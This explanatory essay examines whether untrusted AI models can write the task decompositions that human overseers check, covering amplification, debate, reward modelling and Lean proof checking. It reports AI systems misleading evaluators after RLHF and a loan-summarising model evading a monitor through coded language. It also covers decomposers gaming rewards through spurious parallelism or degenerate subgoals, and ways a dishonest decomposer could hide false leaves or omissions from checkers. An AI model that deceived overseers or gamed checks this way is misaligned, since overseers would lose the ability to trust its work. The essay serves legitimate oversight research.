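# Untrusted AI models as writers of the task decompositions that people check

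## How a question is split, answered and checked

A decomposition is a set of smaller questions whose answers should together settle a larger one. People use decompositions when a question is too big to consider all at once. An auditor, for example, checks a company's accounts line by line, and a court separates questions of fact from questions of law. AI safety researchers study decompositions because some of the work that developers would like to give to AI models is so hard that no person can judge the finished result. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. A person might be able to judge such work after some years, for instance by watching economic growth, but feedback that slow is of little use for training a model. If a person can judge the pieces,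 splitting the work may make supervision possible.

The overseer is the person who decides whether to accept the work, despite being weaker than the model at the task. The decomposer is whoever writes the decomposition. When the decomposer is a strong model, the overseer checks pieces that the model chose and worded, and the value of the check depends on how well the model chose them. A decomposer is untrusted when the overseer cannot assume that it is honest.

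### The hospital's question

Suppose a hospital has to decide whether to move its patients from the drug it uses now to a new one. The decision turns on whether the new drug works, what side effects it has and what it costs. Each of these is still too broad to answer at a glance, so each splits again:

- Should the hospital switch to the new drug?
  - Does the new drug work better than the old one?
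    - In trials that compared the two, what share of patients recovered on each?
    - Were the trial patients similar in age and health to the hospital's own?
  - What side effects does it have?
    - How many trial patients stopped taking it because of side effects?
    - Does it react badly with other medicines that the hospital's patients take?
  - What does it cost?
    - What is the price of a course of treatment?
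    - What extra tests or nursing time does it require?

The question at the top is the root, and everything below it is a subquestion. The six subquestions at the bottom are leaves, which people judge directly instead of splitting further, by reading a trial report or asking the pharmacy for a price. At each level above the leaves, a joining step infers the answer from the answers below it. Three of the joining steps here are fairly small, but the one at the root is larger and depends on more than facts. If the new drug cures five more patients in every hundred, makes ten more nauseous and costs twice as much, the hospital can't decide whether to switch from those figures alone.

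Christiano and colleagues worked through a tree of nearly the same shape for a city choosing between two public transit designs. The subquestions cover how useful each design is, how their total costs compare and what the risks are. The researchers noted that combining the answers requires value judgements about how to weigh benefits and which risks are acceptable.

### Splitting, answering and joining

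A tree like this involves three jobs: splitting the question, answering the parts and joining the answers. One person can do all three, or several people can share them. In the hospital, the chief pharmacist might split the question, junior staff might answer the parts and a committee might join the answers.

Models can take over the jobs one at a time. In the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, a human expert picks the subquestions, copies of a model answer them, and the expert combines the answers. Their experiments were simpler, with five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network, and a hand-written program in place of the expert, so they did not test whether people can split messy real questions well. Christiano and colleagues also briefly mention that a sufficiently sophisticated model could itself "identify a useful subquestion" and help combine the answers,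 which would leave the human little to do except check.

Splitting a question, answering its leaves and joining the answers require different abilities, which affects who can check each job. Answering a leaf requires access to the facts and perhaps one narrow skill. Joining requires seeing all the answers at once and having some idea of what the hospital values. Splitting requires enough knowledge of the subject to see what the decision depends on, which is the knowledge an overseer is most likely to lack. For example, a committee member with no training in pharmacology can read a price list but may never think to ask about interactions between medicines.

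### Five methods that rely on splitting

**Factored cognition** means solving a hard problem through many small pieces of work, each done with little context. The term comes from the research non-profit Ought, whose *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes and a computer, and may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves who work so fast that each answer comes back at once. If every copy also has 100 helpers, the second level holds 10,000 of them. Ought wanted to find out which problems this arrangement could and couldn't solve.

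**HCH** is the idealised version of the same arrangement. The name is deliberately circular, standing for "humans consulting HCH". It describes a tree in which a person answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, without end. Paul Christiano described it in 2016 as a way to define a person's considered judgement. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained it to the podcast host Daniel Filan using the example of choosing where to go on holiday, in which one copy looks up flight prices, another looks up climates and another checks travel restrictions. Nobody can build the full tree. It is expected to give good answers because every position in it holds a person who is trying to help, including the person who splits the question.

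**Amplification**, which Christiano and colleagues set out in a 2018 paper, is an attempt to approximate that tree with machine learning. A person answers a harder question by consulting many copies of a model on subquestions. Developers then train a new model on the results and repeat the cycle with the better model. The trained model generally does not reproduce the tree when it answers, because the tree served only to produce training data.

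*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes **recursive reward modelling**. In ordinary reward modelling, a user gives feedback on a model's behaviour, and a second model learns to predict that feedback. Its predictions serve as the reward in further training. The recursive version uses models trained on easier tasks to help the user evaluate work on the next, harder one. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, the evaluation is split up rather than the writing. Helper models summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop, so the user need not read the whole book.

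**Debate** is a procedure in which two models argue opposing sides and a weaker judge decides. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The argument follows one branch of the tree rather than the whole tree. In the hospital's case, one model argues for the switch, and the other objects that the drug reacts badly with a common blood thinner. The first replies that a lower dose avoids the problem, and the judge ends up reading one paragraph of the prescribing information. Irving and colleagues compared this to watching a single game between two strong Go players. An amateur cannot evaluate the moves, but the result is still evidence about who plays better.

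The methods divide the three jobs differently.

| Method | Splitting | Answering | Joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factored cognition | Whoever holds the question | Others, with little context | Whoever holds the question |
| HCH | The person | Copies of the person | The person |
| Amplification | A person, later perhaps the model | Copies of the model | A person, perhaps with the model's help |
| Recursive reward modelling | The user, or a model that proposes how to split the evaluation | Models trained earlier | The user |
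| Debate | The two debaters | The two debaters | The debaters argue for it; the judge decides |

HCH is the only scheme in which the splitter is, by definition, a trustworthy person. Amplification and recursive reward modelling start with a person as the splitter but allow a model to take over, while in debate the models do the splitting from the start.

### Three ways to be untrusted

If a model writes the hospital's tree and omits the question about other medicines, the committee receives five leaves that are all sensible and easy to check. The omission could have at least three different explanations.

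The model may be deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. A deceptive model would omit the question to keep the answer from turning the committee against the drug. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of deception in language models, says documented cases have established that models can deceive strategically, but the conditions under which they will are still an open question.

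Another explanation is that developers trained the model to win approval. If the people who rated its earlier work preferred short, confident trees, training will have favoured them without any plan to mislead. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning on human feedback, the common method of training a model to give answers that people rate highly. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. They approved the model's output more often after it was trained this way, although it was hardly more correct. In one of the story settings, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

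That experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). They found that the model that supplied the reward never saw the stories, and that the model in training saw them cut so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to determine the answer. A model without that information can still learn to sound convincing. When they repaired one of the story settings and used a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But the original results can't establish how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training.

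The model may instead make an honest mistake that people miss. For example, it may have learned from trials that excluded patients on other medicines, and so have no data on how the drug interacts with them. Smith and colleagues distinguish this kind of error from deception. They are right to do so when judging a model's character, but the distinction makes no difference to the patients.

An overseer who sees only the tree cannot tell these explanations apart, because the tree is the same in each case. In a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra compared the overseer to an eight-year-old who has inherited a company and must hire an adult to run it. The applicants include saints who want to help, sycophants who want to please, and schemers who want the company. All of them can pass any test the child can devise. Cotra argued that punishing bad behaviour after the fact may not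 help much, since it could produce a model that corrects people's errors or one that covers its tracks better.

More evidence about the model only partly narrows down the explanations. The committee could ask it directly whether the new drug reacts with blood thinners. A correct reply would make ignorance less likely, but it would not separate a schemer from a sycophant. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly tests whether a model was capable enough, in order to separate strategic deception from a benign lack of ability, which it calls a central challenge. Smith and colleagues add that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so two conflicting answers need not include a lie.

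Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been planning to conceal something, or it may have picked up a reflex without any awareness of it. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely but say that only further investigation could settle it. They suggest testing for the difference by changing the circumstances and seeing how the model responds. A committee could try a similar test by telling the model that a pharmacologist will read the tree. If the missing question then appeared, though, a wish to avoid being caught and a wish to please the new reader would explain it equally well.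 A check on decompositions therefore has to catch a missing question whatever the reason it was left out.

### Checking a tree instead of an answer

If the model had returned only the word "switch", the committee would have had almost nothing to inspect. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They make an exception for yes-or-no questions, where the answer carries so little information that judging it can be as hard as finding it. They argue that evaluating becomes easier than producing again if the answer must come with an explanation. A decomposition can serve as this explanation.

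In its tutorial, Ought (2022) likewise distinguishes systems that people supervise by their reasoning steps from systems that they supervise by their final results. Its example is an AI business adviser. Developers can train the adviser on returns, which favours decisions that look good in hindsight, or on the judgement of a supervisor who uses AI tools to examine each decision beforehand. In the hospital example, judging by results would mean switching the drug and counting the patients harmed.

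The committee has to make three kinds of judgement to check the tree beforehand. It can compare the answer at each leaf with a trial report or a price list. It can read the answers together and judge whether the conclusion follows. It also has to decide whether these were the right questions, and it has no document to consult for that. A bare answer doesn't call for this last judgement because it contains no selection of questions to assess.

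How complete the tree must be depends on its use. Christiano and colleagues accepted subquestions that help at all, because in amplification a slightly better answer is enough to train the next model. Leike and colleagues, who split up an evaluation, required the split to be exhaustive because if the user neglects one aspect of the result, training may push that aspect in any direction. A tree that an untrusted model offers as grounds for accepting its conclusion must come close to the stricter standard, at least for any question that could reverse the decision. Leike and colleagues proposed having one model write the decomposition and another point out what it omits. Their alternative was to judge the decomposition by its eventual results in the world, but then the hospital would again have to wait for those results.

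## Why models come to write the decompositions

In the 2018 amplification scheme, people write the first decompositions, but a model soon writes most of them. This is mainly because training requires a very large number of answered questions, and no expert has time to split them all.

### The training loop

The scheme of Christiano and colleagues has three participants. H is a human expert, X is the model that learns to answer questions, and H′ is another model that learns to stand in for the expert. Four processes run at the same time:

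1. The expert receives a question, writes a subquestion and gets X's answer to it. After doing this a fixed number of times, the expert answers the original question. The system stores a transcript of every subquestion, reply and final answer.
2. H′ trains on the transcripts. It learns to predict which subquestion the expert would write next and what final answer the expert would give.
3. H′ takes the expert's place on a fresh supply of questions. It writes the subquestions, X answers them, and H′ joins the answers. The system keeps only each question and its final answer.
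4. X trains on those pairs and learns to give the final answer directly.

In the hospital, the chief pharmacist might split a few thousand drug decisions into subquestions by hand. H′ would learn from these examples to include a subquestion about interactions with other medicines, and it would then split the next million decisions. X would learn to answer "should the hospital switch?" without a tree of subquestions.

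At first X answers at random, so its replies are useless. The expert can still answer the easiest questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. The expert can then use X's simple answers to work out slightly harder ones, which X also learns. H′ has to keep learning too, because the expert's next move depends on X's replies, which keep changing.

Christiano and colleagues expected H′ to need far less data than X, since H′ learns only how to split questions and combine replies. Their experiments supported this for simple algorithms. In one task, X had to apply a shuffling rule to a number many times. The hand-written program that stood in for the expert split the task in half. To apply the rule 20 times, it asked for the result of applying it 10 times, then asked for the rule to be applied 10 more times to that result. To find the distance between two points in a network, the program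 asked for the first stop on the route and then for the distance from there. The problems started small and grew whenever X reached 85% accuracy.

H′ needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program to learn to split questions, depending on the task. Ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question and, at worst, modestly more training steps. But a programmer could write the splitting rule for each task in a few lines, which isn't possible for drug decisions.

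Later language models could copy a way of splitting up problems from a few examples in a prompt. EleutherAI gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, functions defined in terms of other functions. GPT-3 listed the values it needed, worked them out and combined them. With one layer of nesting, it was right 22.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% when it answered directly. With three layers, its accuracy fell to 0.9%, because a mistake at any step could spoil the result. On multiple-choice word problems, where no single method gives the steps, it scored about 22% even with worked examples, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Current models are far better at such problems, but the difference between copying a method and devising one is still relevant.

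### A split that the model cannot influence

The model does not have to choose how a task is split. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used a fixed rule to cut novels into chunks short enough for a version of GPT-3 to read, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. The model summarised each chunk, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. Each step shortened the text by a factor of about five to ten.

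People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries to provide a reward. They judged each summary only against the text the model had summarised, so they could rate the final summary by reading a few pages of earlier summaries. If they had needed to read whole books, each comparison would have cost over 50 times as much.

Wu and colleagues tested their models on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in the training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries on a seven-point scale. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six and over 15% scored five, but its average score was well below that of the human summaries. Scores for whole books were lower than scores for any single step, because errors built up from step to step.

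This design gives a model little opportunity to use the split to manipulate the process. The model can't choose where to split the book, and Wu and colleagues trained it on each summary separately, without passing reward between parts of the tree. It therefore gets no extra reward for writing a chapter summary that makes the book summary easier to approve.

A fixed rule for splitting a text can also cause errors. A model summarizing a chunk of *Pride and Prejudice* reported a marriage proposal because someone asked for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only its chunk. In a mystery, a clue may look trivial until the last chapter. Wu and colleagues thought a learned way of splitting might fix some of these errors, but doubted it would help with a growing love or resentment that shows only in small details, each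 too minor for a chapter summary.

### Why people do not remain the decomposers

A fixed rule works well for splitting up a summarising task because each part is also a summarising task. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of ways to improve models' answers by spending more computation on them, finds that human-written splits are well suited to work with a known process, such as software development, which can go from design to coding, review and testing. A fixed list of steps reduces the computation a model needs and makes its work more predictable, but it can't adapt to each case. A hospital that used one checklist for every new drug, for example, could miss a drug's main danger because it wasn't on the list.

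A person could instead write a new decomposition for each question, but that takes expert time and requires someone who knows what the answer depends on. Theoretical work on checking stronger systems has a similar limit. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) designs procedures that let a weak verifier check a powerful prover. The verifier has a full description of the computation and lacks only the power to run it. The paper leaves open the case in which people don't know how to do the task at all, and those people would struggle to write the decomposition too.

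*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment that tested how well people can divide up problems they do understand. The experiment grew out of Ought's work on factored cognition and involved 103 volunteer programmers between September and November 2018. Each player spent ten minutes on a problem, then passed the notes and code to a new player who had seen none of the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that call for a computer program, and each would have taken one player working alone 20 to 90 minutes. The players started 40 problems and solved four.

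Some players opened a ten-page document and spent their whole turn reading it. The longest chain had 41 players and probably failed because of one wrong line of code, which nobody found in the time allowed. One participant recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Someone had to understand the full problem well enough to define that step, even though the player who carried it out did not need to.

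The result of four out of 40 is better than it sounds. The players worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range one person would have needed. Most players worked on only a few problems and had little time to develop good habits. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare relay with solo work, and concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient. They also noted that a relay is a chain, whereas Ought's later experiments used trees whose parts people could solve independently.

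### The dispute over whether hard problems can be split

Some alignment researchers thought the relay's failure was predictable. They argue that companies divide intellectual work badly despite strong commercial reasons to do it well. Engineers on a shared product have to explain things to one another constantly, because the best fix for a faulty laser may be a change to the software. A business owner and a lawyer who draft a contract together usually produce a worse one than an owner who knows contract law would. Even if both do their best, the lawyer doesn't know everything the owner wants, and the owner doesn't know which wishes have legal consequences. On this view, HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves, is an enormous bureaucracy and would fail as bureaucracies do.

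Defenders reply that economists trace much of the inefficiency of organisations to conflicts of interest, which the copies would not have. The copies could also learn one elaborate way of working together and all use it, whereas a company has to train each employee. The tree could be far larger than any company. If every copy consults two others, the hundredth level contains about 2^100 copies. Some defenders had predicted that ten minutes would be too short for the harder relay problems, so the outcome did not change their minds.

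The sceptics answer that people with shared goals still lack information about one another. Residents of one shared house during the Covid pandemic trusted each other's reports but spent hours each week negotiating rules about outings. Nobody knew how much an outing was worth to someone else, so charging a price for infection risk saved them much of that time. Sceptics also doubt that size helps, since large bureaucracies seem to work worse than small ones. In a huge tree, a persuasive but false message could travel upwards because each honest reader thought it worth passing on.

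These are mostly arguments from analogy, and both sides can find examples. Production lines split some kinds of work very well, but people disagree about how many important problems can be split that way. Because the parts in a tree are themselves split again, one part that can't be split well can make the whole decomposition fail. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) treats the question as open for research tasks that lack a clear standard of success. One of its examples is judging how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether another model is scheming. Experts may disagree about this even when it is posed as a separate subquestion, and a wrong judgement could invalidate the conclusion. The paper argues that splitting is still useful as long as people judge each part more reliably than they would judge the whole.

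Another difficulty is that people often find the right subquestion only after answering several that turn out not to matter. This casts doubt on Christiano and colleagues' assumption that splitting a problem is easier than solving it without help. Suppose each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed fraction c, so that t answers multiply it by (1 + c)^t. If c is 0.1, 20 answers multiply understanding by about 7 and 100 answers by about 14,000. A person with time for only 20 questions then ends up understanding far less than someone with time for 100. Asking helpers which questions to ask doesn't remove the limit, because the helpers need the same understanding to reply. The formula is only an illustration, but it describes the familiar experience of being stuck for lack of a new way to look at the problem.

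If this argument is right, it counts against using people with little time as decomposers, but much less against using a strong model. A model that has already worked through a problem can use its solution to choose the subquestions, much as a textbook can set out in ten steps a proof that took mathematicians years to find. The overseer may then receive a better decomposition than any person could have written, but is poorly placed to tell whether it is fair.

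### From copying people's splits to earning approval

A model can learn to split questions by copying people, as H′ does. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this imitative amplification when developers repeatedly train a model to imitate a person who has access to that same model. A faithful imitator splits questions much as the person would, so it has the same blind spots and can't discover a better way to split than the ones it has seen. Imitation also becomes difficult when a person with many copies of the model is far more capable than one copy, because a single copy may be unable to reproduce the group's work.

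The alternative is to reward the model for its results. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) describes a version in which the model proposes an answer X and an amplified overseer, made up of many copies of the model, scores it. Training moves the model's parameters in the direction s(X) · ∇ log p(X), where s(X) is the score and p(X) is the probability that the model gives this answer, so answers that score well become more likely. The answer can itself be a choice of subquestion, so the model can learn to split problems better than the people who first showed it how. William_S added that the model might also come to behave very differently from those people, and that developers might want to limit how different it could become.

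William_S also argued that imitation and reward would lead to the same answers given unlimited computation. But in that comparison, the imitated process searches possible answers for the one with the highest score. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected that this was effectively reinforcement learning. A model that copies the decompositions people write doesn't run such a search, so the choice of training method affects which decompositions it produces.

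Rewarding approval can go wrong in the hospital example. Suppose the model has two ways to split the drug question and uses each half the time. One includes the question about other medicines, which is hard to settle, and the committee approves the resulting recommendation 60% of the time. The other leaves that question out, and the committee approves 90% of the time, so the average approval rate is 75%. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each result with the average, so the shorter tree earns +0.15 on average and the fuller one −0.15. Because the reward depends on approval and not on whether the drug is safe, the model gradually stops asking about other medicines.

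Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, raised a more general version of this worry in reply to William_S. If the overseer has any weakness, long enough training will produce an answer that exploits it. That answer will score well, so training will make it more common. William_S agreed, and thought that imitation could have the same problem. William_S suggested that the overseer could use more computation as training produced more answers, or could reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one, but described both ideas as hopes that still needed to be worked out.

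### What the rewards measure in 2026

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to divide up tasks, mostly to make the models faster or more capable. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a decomposer writes subquestions for another model and earns a reward if they help that model reach the correct answer. The researchers multiply this reward by a formatting reward, so good formatting can't make up for useless subquestions. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trains a small model to assign work to other models and tools. Its reward is the sum of four scores: one for matching a known final answer, one for correct formatting, one for running tasks in parallel and trying different tools, and one for efficiency.

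*E³-Orch* (2026) rewards performance, low cost and what it calls "completeness". Plans are complete in this sense if they are well formed and other models can carry them out, even if something important is missing. For example, a hospital tree could be complete without the question about other medicines.

None of these rewards directly measures whether a decomposition covers everything that matters or whether a person could follow it. Rewarding correct answers gives some indirect protection, since a decomposer that omits the deciding question will often get the answer wrong, but this works only because the researchers already know the answers. When nobody does, the reward has to come from something else, such as an overseer's approval, and a decomposer can then gain from an omission that the overseer misses.

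Training can reward bad splits even when the tasks have known answers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 to direct up to 100 helper models at once. Early in training, models of this kind tend to do all the work themselves, so Moonshot added a reward for creating helpers. A model can earn this reward by starting many helpers without meaningfully dividing the task, which Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism". To prevent that, Moonshot also rewarded the share of helpers that finished their subtasks.

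An orchestrator could presumably earn that reward too by assigning trivial subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduces both extra rewards to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the overall result. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, explains that this stops the model from collecting reward for unnecessary parallel work. It adds that Moonshot has not published enough detail to reproduce the method.

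*Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) reports a more direct failure. The task is to write a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. A decomposer proposes an intermediate goal, and a second model, which stays fixed during training, writes the piece of program that should reach it. The decomposer's reward rises with the probability that the second model assigns to the correct piece of program, and does not directly measure whether the proposed goal matches the correct one.

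When the researchers trained the decomposer on this reward alone, it ended up producing degenerate goals that the second model happened to be able to handle on the training data. Only 2–9% of its decompositions were correct in training, and the system solved fewer than 20% of the test tasks. These figures come from a single training run on small programs, and the second model solved the goals rather than judging them. Still, the decomposer had adapted to the second model's quirks instead of learning to divide the problem. The researchers avoided the collapse by adding supervised training, in which a model learns from correct examples. This is harder to do for problems that people cannot split well themselves, because someone has to supply the examples.

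## The argument that checking the parts is enough

Rewarding a decomposer for approval would do little harm if only sound decompositions could win approval. The usual reason to expect this is that an overseer who has checked every part has in effect checked the conclusion. This argument doesn't assume that the decomposer is honest, but it depends on four other premises, and a dishonest decomposer benefits whenever one of them fails.

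### The premises

The decomposer splits the original question, x, into a list of subquestions, y, whose answers form a list, z. The joining step, M, then gives the answer to x as M(x, y, z). M takes the subquestions as well as the answers because a list of answers such as "yes, no, yes" means nothing by itself. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same notation in a theory of debate where every answer is yes or no. If every question splits into q parts and the splitting goes d levels deep, the tree of questions has q^d leaves.

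Their simplest example is a long computation. Suppose x is the question of whether a computer carried out 1,024 steps correctly. The decomposer splits x into a question about the first 512 steps and one about the last 512, and keeps halving until, after ten rounds, each leaf covers a single step. M returns yes only if both halves are correct. In the hospital's tree, x is the question of whether to switch drugs, y contains the questions about benefits, side effects and cost, and M is the committee's method of weighing the three answers.

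The argument for trusting the conclusion assumes that:

1. If every answer in z is right, M(x, y, z) is the right answer to x.
2. The overseer reads each subquestion in the sense that M needs.
3. The overseer judges each leaf well, and the errors do not all fall together.
4. If an answer is wrong, the checking will reach it.

Suppose all of this holds and the conclusion is still wrong. Then at least one answer in z must be wrong. If that answer belongs to a subquestion that splits further, one of the answers below it must be wrong too, and so on down to a leaf. The checking reaches that leaf, the overseer understands it and sees that it is false, and the tree fails the check. So the conclusion of a tree that passes is right, or very probably right, since people make some mistakes.

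A decomposer gains most when correct answers to the parts don't settle the whole, because it can then defend a false conclusion using only true leaves. The hospital's tree without the question about other medicines is an example. Checking the leaves more carefully doesn't help, and may only make the committee more confident. In the computation, M can catch this kind of omission by confirming that the two halves cover all 1,024 steps, but no similar rule can confirm that a tree covers all of a drug's possible dangers. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a version of this problem in tests with human debaters, where each claim was correct but the claims together were misleading.

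Every leaf can also pass when the joining step uses an answer in a different sense from the one the checker meant. For example, a committee member asked "Is the new drug safe for patients over 70?" might think of patients who take no other drugs, like those in the trial, and correctly answer yes. The joining step then treats that yes as covering patients who also take a blood thinner. Barnes and Christiano's debaters could exploit this kind of ambiguity by making a vague statement early and choosing its meaning later.

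If the overseer judges some kinds of leaf badly, the decomposer can put its false claim in a leaf of that kind. The overseer's average accuracy then gives little reassurance, because the decomposer does not pick leaves at random. And if the checking can miss a wrong answer, the decomposer can hide a single false leaf in a tree too large for anyone to read. Barnes and Christiano found that a false leaf can be so well hidden that even an expert opponent can't find it.

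### How small errors add up

Suppose each question splits into three subquestions, for four levels, which gives 81 leaves. If the overseer misjudges each leaf 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of judging all 81 correctly is 0.99^81, or about 44%. The tree also has 40 joining steps. If the overseer misjudges those at the same rate, the chance of judging everything correctly falls to about 30%. For a 95% chance of judging all the leaves correctly, the overseer could misjudge only about one leaf in 1,600.

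If a false leaf is as easy to judge as a true one, these errors mostly hurt honest decomposers. Suppose the overseer accepts a tree only if every leaf looks true. A tree of 81 true leaves passes 44% of the time. A tree with one false leaf passes less than 0.5% of the time, because the overseer must wrongly accept that leaf and make no mistake on the other 80. But if the decomposer finds a false claim that the overseer accepts half the time, its tree passes about 22% of the time, half as often as the honest one.

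The hospital could ask three people to judge each leaf and go with the majority. If they make their mistakes independently, that would reduce the error rate per leaf from 1% to about 0.03%, and the honest tree would pass about 98% of the time. But the second and third opinions add nothing when all three people learned the same wrong fact from the same textbook.

Shared errors also weaken a conclusion that rests on several pieces of evidence. Suppose five trials favour the new drug, and the conclusion fails only if at least three are unsound. The committee has approved all five, but each still has a 10% chance of being unsound. The conclusion then fails about 0.9% of the time if those chances are independent, but 10% of the time if they all come from a single mistake that would make all five trials unsound.

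### Finding one false leaf among a thousand

The figures so far apply only if someone checks every leaf, which isn't possible in a very large tree. If a tree has 1,024 leaves and one is false, checking 50 at random finds it about 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the overseer would need to check 973. With ten false leaves, 50 checks find at least one about 40% of the time, and if a tenth of the leaves are false, that rises to 99.5%.

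Spot checks work well when a conclusion can be wrong only if many of its parts are wrong. Suppose 1,024 patients took a new drug and 60% recovered, compared with a well-established 50% on the old one. To fake that difference, someone would have to falsely record about 100 patients as recovered, and 50 randomly chosen records would almost certainly include at least one of them. But in the 1,024-step computation, one wrong step is enough to make the result wrong.

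Developers might try to make up for a low chance of detection with a heavy penalty. If a false tree earns one point when it passes and the checks catch it 5% of the time, the penalty must be about 20 points to cancel the average gain from cheating. But honest trees would sometimes be penalized too. Even if every leaf is true, an overseer who misjudges 1% of leaves will raise at least one alarm in 50 checks about 39% of the time. With one false leaf in the tree, that chance rises only to about 42%. An alarm is therefore very weak evidence of cheating, unless the overseer can recheck the suspect leaf and correct any misjudgment.

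Debate is meant to improve these odds by having an opponent search for the false leaf. An opponent who knows where it is can name the half of the tree that contains it, then the half of that half, and reach it in ten binary choices. The overseer then judges one leaf instead of 1,024. A tree with about a million leaves would take 20 choices.

But the opponent has to know which half to choose. One who picks correctly 90% of the time at each step reaches the false leaf about 35% of the time, and one who guesses reaches it once in 1,024 attempts. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if people can't rely on opponents to find flaws, they should trust only arguments whose flaws a random search would find. Such an argument either is small or can be wrong only if it contains many errors. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

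### Proofs that a program checks

The argument works best for mathematical proofs that a computer can check, such as those written in the programming language Lean. A Lean proof is a decomposition with the theorem at the root, lemmas (smaller results that support the theorem) as the subquestions, and logical inferences as the joining steps. A small program called the kernel checks every step against basic logical axioms. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel is an old-fashioned program that follows its instructions literally and works quite differently from an AI model.

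In this setting, the rules of logic guarantee that correct lemmas lead to a correct theorem, and every symbol has an exact definition. The kernel rarely makes mistakes and checks every step, so a false step is as easy to catch among millions as among ten. The proof's author can be dishonest, careless or a machine without affecting whether the proof passes.

*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) gives an example of what complete checking can catch. ChatGPT had drafted a proof that relied on a function never giving the same output for two different inputs. The mathematicians had Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, translate their results into Lean. After the Lean proof was finished, they were confused to notice that ChatGPT's function sometimes repeated an output. When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language,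 they found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked. It could not have completed the proof without fixing this gap.

The largest test so far came in November 2026, when Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, with help from the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said the work with AI had produced over 250,000 pages, and admitted to presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. So even Alpöge could not vouch for every part of the proof from personal understanding.

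A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that it was correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts check. The communities confirmed four things:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
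- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools compared it with the theorem that Alpöge had proved.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The communities ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the central theorems relied on only three standard axioms. It also quotes mathematician Daniel Litt, who thought the proof was extremely likely to be correct but said no human understood it yet. People had good reason to accept the conclusion before they could follow the argument. Researchers hope decompositions will make this possible in other fields.

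The checker can still be wrong. In July 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers (IT之家, *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞*, 2026). Lean's developers fixed the bug the day they received the report. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that some people feared a model might exploit one instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner, who works on Lean, had never seen a model do this unless told to.

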